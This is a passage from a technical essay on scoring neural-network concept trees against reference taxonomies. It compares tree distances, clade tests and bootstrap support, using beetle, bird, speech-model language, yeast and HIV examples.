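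In that case the scale runs from 0.09 for a tree that contains every reference split to 0.91 for one that contains none. The best tree recovers 11 of the 34 reference splits, about a third, while a random tree with 44 leaves would usually recover none. Its score of 0.65 is therefore much better than chance, although it is closer to the worst possible score than to the best.

### One leaf in the wrong place

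The other 23 reference splits could be missing because the network mixed up beetles throughout the tree, or because it placed a few genera far from their relatives. Robinson-Foulds distance cannot distinguish these cases.

Moving a single leaf can raise the normalized distance between two trees to 1, the worst possible score. A tree shaped like a ladder, with leaves 1 to 20 branching off one after another, has 17 splits, which separate leaves 1 and 2 from the rest, leaves 1 to 3 from the rest, and so on. If leaf 1 moves to the far end, next to leaf 20, it goes from being on the same side as leaf 2 in every split to being on the opposite side in every split. The two trees then have no splits in common, so all 34 count as differences. *Spectral cluster supertree* gives this weakness as a reason to use a second tree distance.

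The quartet distance for the same move is 0.20. Of the 4,845 quartets, all 969 that include leaf 1 change, and the other 3,876 stay the same. In a tree with n leaves, each leaf belongs to 4/n of the quartets, so moving one leaf can change the distance by at most 4/n. For a tree of eight concepts the limit is 0.5, which is still a severe penalty.

Robinson-Foulds distance also reaches its maximum on ordinary trees, not just on extreme cases like the 20-leaf ladder. *Robust Analysis of Phylogenetic Tree Space* (Smith, 2021) reports a test on 100,000 pairs of random 11-leaf trees. Robinson-Foulds distance gave the maximum score to 86,336 pairs, and the quartet distance gave it to one pair. Another test checked whether moving a large group increases the distance more than moving a small group equally far. Robinson-Foulds distance failed in all 289 cases and the quartet distance in 17.

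One strength of Robinson-Foulds distance is that it always rose, as it should, when the same group moved progressively farther through the tree. The quartet distance made 94 ordering errors out of a possible 545. Robinson-Foulds distance is also quick to compute and easy to explain, and a score of 0 on binary trees is unambiguous.

### Giving credit for similar splits

Martin Smith proposed another remedy in 2020, the clustering information distance. It keeps the idea of comparing splits but gives partial credit when two splits are similar. Each split first gets a value in bits, its entropy. If a split divides n leaves into groups of a and b, then

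h = −(a/n) log₂(a/n) − (b/n) log₂(b/n)

This is the average information gained by learning which side of the split a randomly chosen leaf is on. With 20 leaves, an even split gives 1 bit and a split of 2 against 18 gives 0.47 bits, so large groups count more than small ones.

Two splits S and S′ share the information

I(S, S′) = h(S) + h(S′) − h(S, S′)

where h(S, S′) is the entropy of the groups that result from applying both splits at once. The method pairs the splits of one tree with those of the other, using each split at most once, so that the total shared information M is as large as possible. The distance is

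CID = H₁ + H₂ − 2M

where H₁ and H₂ are the summed entropies of the two trees. Dividing by H₁ + H₂ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the ladder example, one split in the old tree separates leaves 1 to 10 from the rest, and its closest match in the new tree separates leaves 2 to 10. Robinson-Foulds distance counts these as two complete errors, but they share 0.76 bits. Over the whole tree, H₁ and H₂ are 13.78 bits each and M is 9.75 bits, which gives a normalized distance of 0.29.

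The clustering information distance did best overall in Smith's comparison. It made no errors on the size of the moved group and eight on the length of the move. Smith also scrambled the data behind trees to increasing degrees and tested whether the distance from the original tree rose accordingly. The clustering information distance passed 941 of 1,000 trials, the quartet distance 809 and the Robinson-Foulds distance 781.

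The measure works on clustering trees from any field. In *Monitoring the Dynamic Networks of Stock Returns*, Farahbakhsh Touli, Nguyen and Bodnar (2022) clustered 28 large Swedish companies by their share prices and used the measure to track how the tree changed from day to day. They chose it over the Robinson-Foulds distance, which can become very large when a single leaf moves.

Normalized clustering information distance does not solve the polytomy problem, however. The perfect nine-species tree is 0.29 from its reference, the same to two decimals as the ladder with a misplaced leaf. Dividing M by the entropy of the reference alone would fix this, because a perfect tree would then recover 100 percent of the reference's information. The next table compares the measures on both examples.

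| Tree distance | Perfect tree, reference with three genera | One leaf moved along a 20-leaf ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson-Foulds, divided by 2n − 6 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Generalized Robinson-Foulds | 0 | 1.00 |
| Quartet | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Generalized quartet | 0 | 0.20 |
| Clustering information, normalized | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Only the generalized quartet distance handles both well. The choice of distance also changes the scores of real trees. For African language families, the same trees from the best method in Pompei and colleagues' study had an average score of 0.27 by generalized Robinson-Foulds distance and 0.09 by generalized quartet distance.

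### Distances that use branch lengths

All these measures ignore branch lengths. The geodesic distance, which Louis Billera, Susan Holmes and Karen Vogtmann introduced in 2001, includes them, and *Computing Geodesic Distances in Tree Space* (2009) gives two algorithms for it. It treats every possible tree as a point in a space. As *PhylaFlow* (2026) explains, trees with the same branching occupy one region, and their internal branch lengths are the coordinates. At the edge of a region a branch has shrunk to zero, leaving a polytomy, and the region meets others in which a different branch can grow. The distance is the length of the shortest path between two trees, which *Geometry of the space of phylogenetic trees with non-identical leaves* (2025) describes as gradually morphing one into the other. A tree with four leaves has only one internal branch. If two such trees both pair a with b,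 and their internal branches are 0.3 and 0.4 long, they are 0.1 apart. If the second tree pairs a with c instead, the first branch must shrink to zero before the other can grow, and the distance is 0.7. A disagreement over very short branches therefore adds little to the distance, which is sensible when those branches may be noise. But human taxonomies have no branch lengths. An analyst could set every branch in the reference to 1, but the score would then depend on that arbitrary choice and on the scale of the network's dissimilarities. The geodesic distance is better suited to comparing two trees from the same network, such as trees from neighboring layers.

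### Testing one category at a time

Checking whether each intended group forms a clade shows which categories failed, unlike a score for the whole tree. Biologists call such a group monophyletic, though they usually mean that it contains all the descendants of a common ancestor.

*CVTree for 16S rRNA* applies this test to a tree of 20,286 microbes. Of the 42 phyla in the reference taxonomy, 36 form a single clade and the other six break into 25 pieces. This count slightly overstates the agreement, because six of the phyla contain only one microbe and pass automatically. Without them, 30 of the remaining 36 phyla pass.

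The failures have different causes. The phylum *Chloroflexota* breaks into four pieces because one other phylum sits inside it. Two members of *Actinomycetota*, by contrast, ended up elsewhere in the tree. Their gene sequences are less than a third of the average length, so the fault may lie in the data rather than in the classification or the method. A concept vector averaged over too few inputs could be misplaced in the same way.

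To summarize such results, the study uses a ratio of entropies that gives large groups more weight:

R = (H_max − H_tree) / (H_max − H_tax)

H_tax is the entropy of the division into intended groups. H_tree is the entropy after each group is divided into the clades it forms in the tree, and H_max is the entropy with every leaf in its own group. If every intended group is a clade, R is 1. Suppose the tree places one of the nine species in the earlier example outside its genus but not inside another. Its genus is then split into a pair and a single species, and R falls to 0.81. For the microbes, R stays above 0.75 from phylum down to genus.

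Two percentages describe a failed category in more detail. For an intended group G and a clade C,

purity = |G ∩ C| / |C|, completeness = |G ∩ C| / |G|

Purity is the share of a clade's members that belong to the group, so outsiders in the clade reduce it. Completeness is the share of the group's members that the clade contains, so members that fall outside the clade reduce it. The group is a clade only if some clade scores 100 percent on both.

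### Birds and the 85 percent rule

Sun (2026), in *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, applied a purity test to a network's own categories. Sun trained an image network to identify more than 10,000 bird species from photographs, without any information about which species belong to the same family or order. Sun then represented each species by its 512 weights in the network's last layer and clustered these vectors using cosine similarity and average linkage.

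The test starts at the root and works down. A branch counts as consistent if more than 85 percent of its species belong to the same taxonomic group, and any others are outliers. Sun found 391 consistent branches at the family level, with 474 outlier species, and 94 at the order level, with 533 outliers. Only about one species in 20 is an outlier at each level, which is impressive for a network that was never given the taxonomy.

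These figures measure purity but not completeness. Ornithologists recognize only about 45 orders and 250 families of birds, so many of these groups must be split across several branches, and the rule counts each part of a split group as a success. A tree that put every species on its own branch would have perfect purity.

The rule can also hide the loss of a whole group. Tinamous are ground-living birds from Central and South America that look like quail. They have their own order, but the network placed them deep among the landfowl, the order of chickens, pheasants and quail. There are roughly 300 species of landfowl and 47 of tinamou, so a branch containing exactly these birds would be about 86 percent landfowl. It would pass, with the tinamous counted only as 47 outliers. A clade test on the tinamous alone might also miss the error, since they could form a clade in the wrong place. Finding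 it requires testing the landfowl or the larger group to which the tinamous belong.

Some of the network's categories reflected how the species were pictured. Many extinct species clustered together, probably because their pictures showed skeletons or artists' reconstructions. Sun had to look at which species were in the group to find this likely cause, because a purity score alone would not have revealed it. Sun removed 249 species from the later analyses, including all the extinct ones.

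### Looks or ancestry

The tinamous' closest relatives include ostriches, emus and kiwis. They resemble quail because of convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals come to look alike because they live in similar ways. The network also put swallows with swifts, and penguins with auks and petrels. These groupings are errors if the reference is supposed to reflect ancestry, but they may be right if it is supposed to reflect appearance.

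Sun argues that the mismatches show the network has learned real biological similarity. That is plausible for the tinamous, since zoologists noted long ago that they resemble landfowl. But Sun reviewed the outliers by hand after seeing the tree, and almost any two birds have something in common. The argument would be stronger if someone had written down a second taxonomy, based on body shape or way of life, before looking at the results.

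A separate test in the same study measures how strongly the vectors reflect ancestry. Its statistic, K, is 1 when related species are as similar as expected if their features had drifted at random since their lineages split. For 198 species with a dated evolutionary tree, K was 0.415. To see what values would arise by chance, Sun shuffled the species names 999 times, and the highest K was 0.363. The vectors therefore reflect ancestry, but much less than the random-drift model would predict.

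The beetle study compares images with evolutionary history, so its score of 0.65 reflects both the network's mistakes and real differences between how beetles look and how they are related. Even a perfect image model might not reach the bottom of the scale. The network placed the genera *Gabronthus* and *Heterothops* closer together than the reference does. The researchers checked one gene and found a similar local grouping, but the overall genetic distance did not support a close relationship, so they left the reference as it was.

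Languages similarly borrow words from their neighbors, which makes them look more closely related than they are. For a network's concepts, an auditor has to decide whether the reference tree should place whales near cows or near sharks before computing any score, since no tree distance can correct for the wrong reference.

### Which measure for which question

| Audit question | Suitable measure |
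|---|---|
| Does the network's tree contradict the reference taxonomy? | Generalized quartet distance, for the whole tree and within each large category |
| Did a particular category stay together? | Clade test, then purity and completeness |
| How much did the branching change between two layers or training runs? | Clustering information or quartet distance |
| Did the branch lengths change too? | Geodesic distance |
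| Did the network reproduce a known binary tree exactly? | Robinson-Foulds distance |

If the audit concerns specific categories, the clade test should come first. It lists which groups passed or failed, so someone can check them against the concepts themselves and see failures that a good average could obscure. The generalized quartet distance is the best single score for the rest of the taxonomy, provided the network's tree is binary. It should come with the score of random trees against the same reference, because a distance of 0.3 is further below chance when random trees score 0.67 than when they score 0.48.

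## Language families inside a speech model: measuring clade support

A clade test gives a pass or fail for one tree, built from one set of recordings, photographs or sentences. Another set would give slightly different average vectors, and the tree might branch differently wherever two mergers were nearly tied. Clade support measures how often a clade survives such changes. *Scaling Self-Supervised Speech Models Uncovers Deep Linguistic Relationships* (Kim, Kim and Mortensen, 2026) reports clade support for a tree of 49 languages built from a speech model. Some of the best-supported branches join languages with no known common ancestor.

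### Felsenstein's bootstrap

The method comes from *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies* (Felsenstein, 1985). Six years earlier, the statistician Bradley Efron had introduced the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary between samples when only one is available. It treats that sample as if it were the whole population and draws new samples from it.

Felsenstein started with a table that has a row for each species and a column for each character, such as the shape of a tooth or the DNA letter at one position. A computer draws columns at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new table as wide as the old one. Some columns appear twice or more and about a third don't appear at all, but every species stays. The computer builds a tree from the new table with the same method as before, then repeats the whole procedure many times. With B rebuilt trees, the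 support for a clade S is

p̂(S) = (number of rebuilt trees that contain S) / B

Two clades that each appear in more than half of the trees must occur together in at least one tree, so they can't contradict each other. All such clades therefore fit into a single tree, the majority-rule consensus tree, and biologists usually write the support values on its branches. Where no grouping reaches a majority, the consensus tree has a polytomy.

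Felsenstein's example used ten kinds of fossil horse and nine characters. Ten different trees fitted the data equally well, and all ten contained the same four clades. When he rebuilt the tree from each of 50 resampled tables, one of these clades appeared 47 times, but the other three appeared only about two-thirds of the time. The agreement among the original ten trees was therefore weaker evidence for those three clades than it might seem.

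Felsenstein also worked out how much evidence a given support value requires in the simplest case, when no characters conflict. If c of the n characters mark a clade, it disappears only when the computer draws none of them, which has a probability of (1 − c/n)ⁿ. With 20 characters, one that marks the clade gives an expected support of 64 percent, two give 88 percent and three give 96 percent, which is above the 95 percent threshold he proposed for calling a clade statistically significant. The threshold applies to one clade at a time, so two clades with 95 percent support each might justify only 90 percent confidence that both are right.

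### The error from a limited number of trees

A support value is itself an estimate, because another batch of random draws would give a slightly different count. Its standard error is

√[p(1 − p) / B]

With 1,000 trees, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points at 50 percent support and 0.7 points at 95 percent. The usual margin of error is twice that, or about 3 points and 1.4 points. *The efficiency of different search strategies* (2005) cites a calculation that a margin of 1 point at 95 percent support takes 1,825 trees. The standard error formula fails close to 100 percent support, and at 100 percent it gives an error of zero. If a clade appears in all 1,000 trees, an exact calculation puts its true support at 99.7 percent or more, with 95 percent confidence.

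This error depends only on the number of trees, so a million resamplings would make it negligible without adding any information about the horses or the languages.

### Four speech models and 49 languages

Kim and colleagues compared four versions of MMS, a family of speech models described in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023). Each version identifies the language of a recording, and the four cover 126, 256, 1,024 and 4,017 languages. The training labels name each recording's language but don't indicate which languages are related.

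The test recordings came from two collections. FLEURS, in which native speakers read sentences aloud, supplied 35 languages. DoReCo, which draws on recordings linguists made to document languages, supplied 14, most of them from the Pacific and the Austroasiatic family of South and Southeast Asia. A model divides a recording into short frames and computes 1,280 numbers for each. The researchers took these numbers from the final layer and averaged them over the frames of each file, then over the files for each language:

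c = (1/N) × Σᵢ [(1/Tᵢ) × Σₜ hᵢₜ]

Here hᵢₜ is the vector for frame t of file i, Tᵢ is the number of frames in that file, and N is the number of files. They then standardized each of the 1,280 dimensions by subtracting its mean over the 49 languages and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives a dimension that barely differs between languages as much weight as one that differs a lot. They built the tree using Ward linkage on Euclidean distances.

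To measure support, they redrew each language's audio files with replacement, recomputed all 49 vectors and built a new tree, 1,000 times.

### The adjusted Rand index

Kim and colleagues measured how well each tree agreed with known language groups by cutting it into K clusters and comparing these with a list of subfamilies. They scored the comparison with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on the Rand index. The Rand index is the share of all pairs of items on which two groupings agree, meaning that both put the pair together or both keep it apart.

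Suppose the reference divides dog, cat, horse, sparrow and eagle into mammals and birds, but the tree's two clusters put the horse with the birds. Of the ten pairs, both groupings put dog with cat and sparrow with eagle, and both separate dog and cat from each bird. They agree on six pairs, so the Rand index is 0.6. That sounds decent, but shuffling the animals among clusters of the same sizes gives 0.52 on average. The adjusted index subtracts this chance level and rescales the result:

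ARI = (RI − E[RI]) / (1 − E[RI])

The chance-corrected score here is (0.6 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.17. A perfect match scores 1, random clusters score 0 on average, and a match worse than chance scores below 0.

The correction matters much more with many small groups. If 49 languages formed 18 groups of two or three, only 44 of the 1,176 pairs would share a group. Random groups of the same sizes would still get a Rand index of 0.93, because almost every pair is separated in both groupings.

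The three smaller models performed about equally well, but the adjusted index rose from 0.47 to 0.74 with the 4,017-language model, which did best at K = 18, the actual number of subgroups. With the group sizes in the last example, 0.47 would mean that the clusters kept about 22 of the 44 related pairs together, and 0.74 would mean about 33. The real sizes will differ, but the improvement probably comes from a modest number of language pairs. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) notes that pair-counting scores can mislead when clusters vary widely in size.

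Kim and colleagues also report that normalized mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one grouping from the other, rose from 0.87 to 0.95. Their score is not corrected for chance. Vinh, Epps and Bailey's *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* examines why such scores need that correction. Random groups of two or three would score about 0.66, so even 0.87 is less impressive than it looks.

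Neither score uses the nesting of the tree. Cutting the tree into 18 clusters tests whether subfamilies stay together, but the score would be the same however those clusters were joined higher up. Only the support values can test the nesting, and Kim and colleagues report them only for the largest model, so it is unclear whether the smaller models have the same branches with less support or different branches.

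### The branches that contradict ancestry

In the tree from the largest model, 37 branches had more than 50 percent support. A binary tree of 49 languages has 47 non-trivial clades, so about ten branching points lacked an arrangement found in most of the trees. Kim and colleagues count 36 of the 37 as matches because each corresponds to an established family grouping or a known case of long-term contact between languages. At least seven of the 37 join languages from different families.

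| Branch | Support | Explanation from Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Māori with English | 100% | Colonial contact and bilingualism |
| Mandarin and Cantonese with Korean and Japanese | 100% | Early Chinese influence in East Asia |
| Dravidian with Indo-Aryan | 96% | Dravidian influence on Indo-Aryan languages |
| Iranian with Turkic | 95% | Centuries of Persian influence |
| Oceanic with Papuan | 74% | Convergence in Melanesia |
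| Oceanic and Papuan with Australian | 57% | Convergence and ancient contact in the Pacific |
| Afroasiatic with Uralic | Over 50% | None, counted as the one mismatch |

If only branches that reflect ancestry counted, at most 30 of the 37 would therefore pass, or 81 percent instead of 97 percent. Two of the branches that failed would have 100 percent support.

The wrong groupings also reduce support for larger families. Indo-European includes both English and the Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi. A tree that joins Indo-Aryan with Dravidian can't also contain Indo-European as a clade, because the joint branch includes Dravidian languages and excludes English. Since that branch appears in 96 percent of the trees, the support for Indo-European can't exceed 4 percent. The branch that joins Māori with English likewise limits the support for Austronesian, the family Māori belongs to. The high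 adjusted Rand index doesn't reflect this, because its reference groups are subfamilies.

As with the quail-like tinamous in the bird tree, these branches are errors only if the reference tree is meant to show ancestry. Māori speakers generally also speak English, and Kim and colleagues cite research on how New Zealand English has changed Māori pronunciation. The Māori branch may therefore be a useful finding for someone studying language contact.

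Accepting either ancestry or contact as an explanation makes the test much easier to pass. Mandarin, Cantonese, Korean and Japanese can form 11 different groups of two or more. Only one, Mandarin with Cantonese, fits known ancestry, because Korean and Japanese have no demonstrated relationship to Chinese or to each other. Chinese influence in East Asia could explain all 11. Trade, migration and empire have connected so many of the world's languages that a random tree would also contain some branches with a plausible history, and nobody has counted how many. The result of 36 out of 37 would be stronger evidence if the researchers had scored random trees against a list of contact groups fixed in advance.

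### The Pacific group at 57 percent

The study's most ambitious claim is about a cluster that joins Oceanic, Papuan and Australian languages. Oceanic languages belong to the Austronesian family, Papuan languages belong to many unrelated families in and around New Guinea, and Australian languages are separate from both. Kim and colleagues call the cluster robust and describe it as some of the first linguistic evidence for a connection between Australian and Papuan languages.

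Support of 57 percent is weak evidence for the cluster. With the margin of error, support is between 54 and 60 percent, far below Felsenstein's threshold, and the cluster was missing from more than 400 of the 1,000 trees. But support counts only exact matches, so if a tree misplaces one language from a group of a dozen, the whole group counts as missing. The average purity and completeness of the best-matching clade in each tree would show whether the rest of the group usually stayed together.

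Kim and colleagues also compared how cleanly each model isolates the Pacific languages. The largest model's Pacific cluster had a precision, or purity, of 1.00, while the smaller models reached 0.92. The published scores imply that the group has about a dozen languages, so 0.92 corresponds to one non-Pacific language in the cluster.

Direct exposure to some of the test languages could explain part of the improvement, although Kim and colleagues conclude that it comes from the greater diversity of the training data. Of the 49 test languages, 34 were in the training data of both of the two largest models, and 11 were in neither. Only the largest model was trained on the other four: Teop and Vera'a (Oceanic), Savosavo (Papuan), and Warlpiri (Australian). All four are in the group whose emergence they are trying to explain.

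The Pacific cluster may also partly reflect differences between fieldwork recordings and read sentences. Māori is the only Pacific language outside the cluster, and it also appears to be the only one whose recordings come from FLEURS, a collection of read sentences. The others come from DoReCo, a collection of fieldwork recordings. Kim and colleagues considered this and point out that two other DoReCo languages, Jahai from the Malay Peninsula and Northern Alta from the Philippines, cluster with their own families. The tree is therefore not sorted purely by collection, but a smaller effect could still separate Māori from its relatives and keep the others together.

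One acoustic result fits either explanation. The dimensions that set the Pacific languages apart were most often linked to the range between loud and quiet moments, which was larger in the Pacific recordings. The researchers had equalized average loudness across files, but this doesn't change the range within each file, which can depend on the microphone, the room and whether someone is reading or telling a story. Recordings of the same language from both collections would help separate the two explanations. If they formed neighboring leaves, the collection would probably matter little.

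### What to redraw

Resampling the audio files can't detect this problem. Every resample draws the Māori files from the same collection, so any peculiarity they share affects all 1,000 trees. More generally, support measures only how well a clade holds up under the kind of variation that the resampling imitates. The meaning of a high value therefore depends on the resampling unit, which here is the audio file.

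| Resampling unit | Meaning of high support | Varied by Kim and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, here audio files | The clade doesn't depend on which recordings were available | Yes |
| Vector dimensions | The clade doesn't depend on a few of the network's numbers | No |
| Concepts, here languages | The clade survives when other leaves are missing | No |
| Training runs | Networks trained afresh also have the clade | No |

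An average over input files becomes more precise as the number of files grows. With 100 independent files, the standard error of each coordinate is a tenth of the spread between files, and with 2,500 it is a fiftieth. The rebuilt trees then hardly differ, and even a clade that rests on a small difference in dissimilarity can reach 100 percent support. Such a value shows that the researchers measured the average precisely, but it does little to explain why two languages are close.

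Törö, Suni and Šimko (*Neighbors and relatives*, 2025) measured the effect of sample size in another speech model. They drew separate sets of recordings and correlated each language's distances to the others between sets. The average correlation was about 0.5 with 10 recordings per language and above 0.9 with 50. But when they built 20 trees from separate sets of 50, only 55 percent of the trees split the Slavic languages into eastern and western branches, as the consensus tree does. The distances can therefore be stable overall even when some clades in the resulting trees are not. With only 20 trees, the margin of error on that 55 percent is about 22 percentage points.

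Files are rarely independent. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) notes that three native speakers record each FLEURS sentence, so several files contain the same words, and one speaker may read many sentences. If each speaker contributes m files, and files by the same speaker have a correlation of ρ, then n files carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. A thousand files from 20 speakers, with a correlation of 0.2, are worth about 93. Redrawing individual files would then make the average look more than three times as precise as it is.

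The remedy is to resample speakers, keeping all of each speaker's files together. Felsenstein describes the same solution for biological characters: after biologists recoded his nine horse characters into 20 yes-or-no columns, the computer had to resample the original nine and keep each one's columns together. For concept vectors made from text, the equivalent is to resample topics or documents instead of sentences.

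**Dimensions.** The closest match to Felsenstein's characters is the 1,280 numbers in each vector, since both are columns in a table with one row per leaf. Redrawing them amounts to giving each dimension a weight, the number of times it was drawn:

d²(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(xₖ − yₖ)²

Software for this already exists. In *An R package for hierarchical clustering with p-values*, Suzuki, Terada and Shimodaira describe pvclust, which can cluster patients by gene activity and test each cluster by resampling the genes. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier paper on pvclust alongside Felsenstein's, but their test differs from both because they resampled files.

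The match with biology is imperfect. Felsenstein assumed that characters evolve independently, and he called correlation between them the most serious challenge to his method. If 50 correlated characters carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, the trees vary too little and the support is too high. A network's dimensions develop together during training and are often strongly correlated. They also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating the axes leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged but can alter the support, because each new dimension is a mixture of the old ones.

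Resampling dimensions is still useful for checking whether a clade depends on a small part of the vector. The Pacific group is a good candidate for this check because, in the largest model, only 169 of the 1,280 dimensions differed significantly between Pacific and other languages, and 25 did so under the strictest correction for multiple tests.

Researchers can't resample concepts with replacement, because a concept drawn twice would pair with its own copy, so they leave some out instead. When Törö and colleagues removed Breton from their tree of 106 languages, French moved to the Romance languages and Hebrew moved next to Persian. Breton had linked French to other languages because it resembled each in different ways. When they removed Albanian and Portuguese, Romanian moved to the South Slavic languages.

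The tree in Kim and colleagues' study could be even more sensitive, because they standardized each dimension over all 49 languages, and removing one changes the coordinates of the rest. To display such effects, Chakerian and Holmes removed each of 16 genes in turn from a clustering of patients and plotted the distances between the resulting trees, which fell into three clusters. The same plot with languages removed would show which languages the tree depends on. Leaving out one item at a time changes the data much less than a bootstrap does, so it is better for finding influential items than for calculating a margin of error.

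Kim and colleagues used one published model of each size. Training a large speech model again is expensive, but without a second run we cannot tell how much of the difference between 0.47 and 0.74 comes from the number of languages and how much from chance in training. Even three runs, the number Sobotka and colleagues used for their invented creatures, could reveal a clade that appears in only one run, though three are too few for a precise support value.

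### Choices that resampling leaves fixed

Kim and colleagues report only one layer, one dissimilarity and one linkage, so all 1,000 trees share these choices too.

Ward linkage could affect the placement of Māori in particular. It multiplies the squared distance between two groups' centers by ab / (a + b), where a and b are the group sizes. This factor is 0.50 for two single languages and 0.92 for a single language joining a group of twelve. If the other Pacific languages had already merged, Ward linkage would pair Māori with another single language up to 36 percent farther away than the center of the Pacific group. Average linkage does not use this factor.

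Törö and colleagues built their tree with a different model, cosine distance and average linkage, so it gives some idea of how much the branches depend on such choices. It also joins the languages of northern and southern India, which makes the link between Dravidian and Indo-Aryan more credible. But Mandarin, Cantonese, Korean and Japanese do not form a clade, because Vietnamese, Thai, Lao and Hakha Chin, a language of Myanmar, join the Chinese languages before Korean and Japanese do. The two studies also cover different languages, so the comparison can't identify the cause of this disagreement. Kim and colleagues could test the effects of the dissimilarity and the linkage separately by rebuilding their trees from the averages they already have, without running the speech model again.

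## Yeast and HIV trees: what a high or low support value means

A wrong clade can reach 100 percent support when a choice shared by every rebuilt tree, such as a poor dissimilarity measure, favors that clade. Biologists found a clear case in 2004, when two methods built conflicting trees from the same yeast genes and every branch of both trees had full support. HIV trees can have the opposite problem, where some well-known groups of the virus get bootstrap support close to zero even though they stay together almost perfectly.

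### One set of yeast genes, two trees

In *Genome-scale approaches to resolving incongruence in molecular phylogenies*, Rokas, Williams and colleagues (2003) compared seven species of *Saccharomyces*, the genus of baker's yeast, with a more distantly related fungus, *Candida albicans*. They chose 106 genes from all 16 chromosomes, totaling 127,026 DNA letters, or about 1 percent of the genome.

Building a separate tree for each gene produced more than 20 different trees, and some of the contradictory branches had over 70 percent support. Fewer than 15 percent of the pairs of gene trees agreed completely. More than half of the pairs would match only with at least two of the eight species removed.

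They then joined each species' genes end to end into one long sequence and analyzed the sequences in three ways. They applied both maximum likelihood, which searches for the tree that makes the data most probable, and maximum parsimony, which searches for the tree that needs the fewest changes, to the DNA. They also applied parsimony to the proteins the DNA encodes. All three analyses gave the same tree, with 100 percent support on each of its five internal branches. Rokas and colleagues concluded that this tree was the true history of the eight species.

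Phillips, Delsuc and Penny (2004), in *Genome-scale phylogeny and the detection of systematic biases*, analyzed the same sequences by minimum evolution. This method reduces the sequences to a table of distances between species, as clustering does with concept vectors, and then looks for the tree with the smallest total branch length. It produced a different tree, also with 100 percent support. *BMGE (Block Mapping and Gathering with Entropy)*, a paper on software for cleaning such data, repeated the analysis with two distance formulas and got the same tree both times. That tree pairs *S. kudriavzevii* with *S. bayanus*, which branch off one after the other in the accepted tree.

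Phillips and colleagues traced the conflict to base composition, the proportions of the four DNA letters A, C, G and T. Some species have more G and C than others, and two species that have both shifted toward G and C match more often by chance. Suppose some positions have changed so many times that no trace of the ancestral letter remains. If G is as common as C, and A as common as T, two species with 60 percent G and C still match at 26 percent of these positions, while a species with 60 percent and one with 40 percent match at only 24 percent. A distance that counts mismatches therefore puts the two species rich in G and C closer together, whatever their ancestry.

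Replacing A and G with one symbol and C and T with another reduced the bias in the yeast data, and the analysis then supported the original tree. In the example, this coding gives every species equal amounts of both symbols, so any two species match by chance at 50 percent of the positions. According to Science in the Classroom's *Do genes favor quality or quantity?*, the composition of many of the yeast genes has shifted at the third letter of each codon, the three-letter unit that specifies one part of a protein. A much smaller sample of genes without such shifts was enough to recover the accepted tree.

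No one observed these yeasts evolving, and the support values gave no reason to prefer either tree, because both had 100 percent support on every branch. The better argument for the original tree is that Phillips and colleagues found a specific flaw in the distances, and correcting it removed the conflict.

### Why more data leaves bias untouched

In a 2012 lecture, *Testing phylogenetic hypotheses*, Holder listed three reasons a tree might be wrong: faulty data, systematic error in the method, and random error from having too little data. The bootstrap measures random error, also called sampling error. Systematic error, or bias, pushes every sample in the same direction.

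A made-up example with three species shows how the two behave as the data grow. Suppose X is really most closely related to Y. Because of their base composition, however, X matches Z but not Y at 8.5 percent of positions, and Y but not Z at 7.5 percent. The difference, δ = 0.01, favors the wrong pair. From one position to the next, it has a standard deviation of σ = 0.4. If the positions are independent, a typical sample of n of them gives the wrong pair a support of about

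Φ(√n × δ / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The next table applies this to samples the size of those in the yeast study.

| Data | Positions | Standard error of the difference | Support for the wrong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average gene | 1,198 | 0.0116 | 81% |
| Three genes | 3,594 | 0.0067 | 93% |
| 20 genes | 23,960 | 0.0026 | Over 99.9% |
| All 106 genes | 127,026 | 0.0011 | 100% |

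The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but δ stays at 0.01. With one gene, a reader might still doubt the pairing of X with Z. With 106 genes, the random error that caused the doubt is almost gone, leaving only the bias.

The real yeast genes can produce the same effect. When Rokas and colleagues joined only the six genes that most strongly paired *S. castellii* with *S. kluyveri*, that pair got 100 percent support, although it contradicts the tree from all 106 genes. They concluded that using many unrelated genes is the best protection. This works when the errors differ from gene to gene, but the shift in base composition affected many genes, and joining them all did not cancel it.

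Genes can also have different histories. A species may inherit one version of a gene from a varied ancestral population while its closest relative inherits another. Richards and Kubatko (2020), in *Bayesian Weighted Triplet and Quartet Methods for Species Tree Inference*, note that joining genes is statistically inconsistent for some species trees, meaning it can keep producing a wrong tree no matter how many genes biologists add. Sharma and Kumar (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships*, list this among the reasons the standard bootstrap can give wrong clades too much support in joined data.

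For a network, n is the number of prompts averaged into each concept vector. More prompts make the averages more precise but don't affect whether the dissimilarity between them reflects meaning. If the dissimilarity also depends on how common a word is, for instance, rare words may cluster together, and thousands more prompts will push the support for that cluster toward 100 percent.

The yeast case suggests two checks. One is to rebuild the tree with another dissimilarity. If two conflicting clades each get 100 percent support, at least one of the dissimilarities is biased for this purpose. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two dissimilarities can share a bias. The other is to vary the type of prompt as well as the number. Rokas and colleagues found that 3,000 letters drawn from all the genes gave one branch an average of 91 percent support, with a margin of error of about 1 point. Three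 whole genes, with slightly more DNA in total, gave it 71 percent, with a margin of 18 points. A thousand prompts from three templates may likewise be less informative than a few hundred from many templates.

### How HIV groups lose their support

*Renewing Felsenstein's phylogenetic bootstrap in the era of big data* (Lemoine, Domelevo Entfellner and colleagues, 2018) shows the opposite failure. The researchers built a tree from 9,147 sequences of one HIV gene, each from a different patient, and then rebuilt it 1,000 times from resampled data. Virologists divide these viruses into subtypes, and the original tree separated the subtypes clearly. Yet the clade for subtype B, with 3,559 sequences, had only 3 percent support.

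Ordinary support counts only exact matches, which become rarer as a clade grows. Suppose each leaf strays from its clade in one tree out of every 1,000, independently of the others. A clade of ten leaves would then stay intact in 99 percent of the trees, but one of 3,559 would do so in

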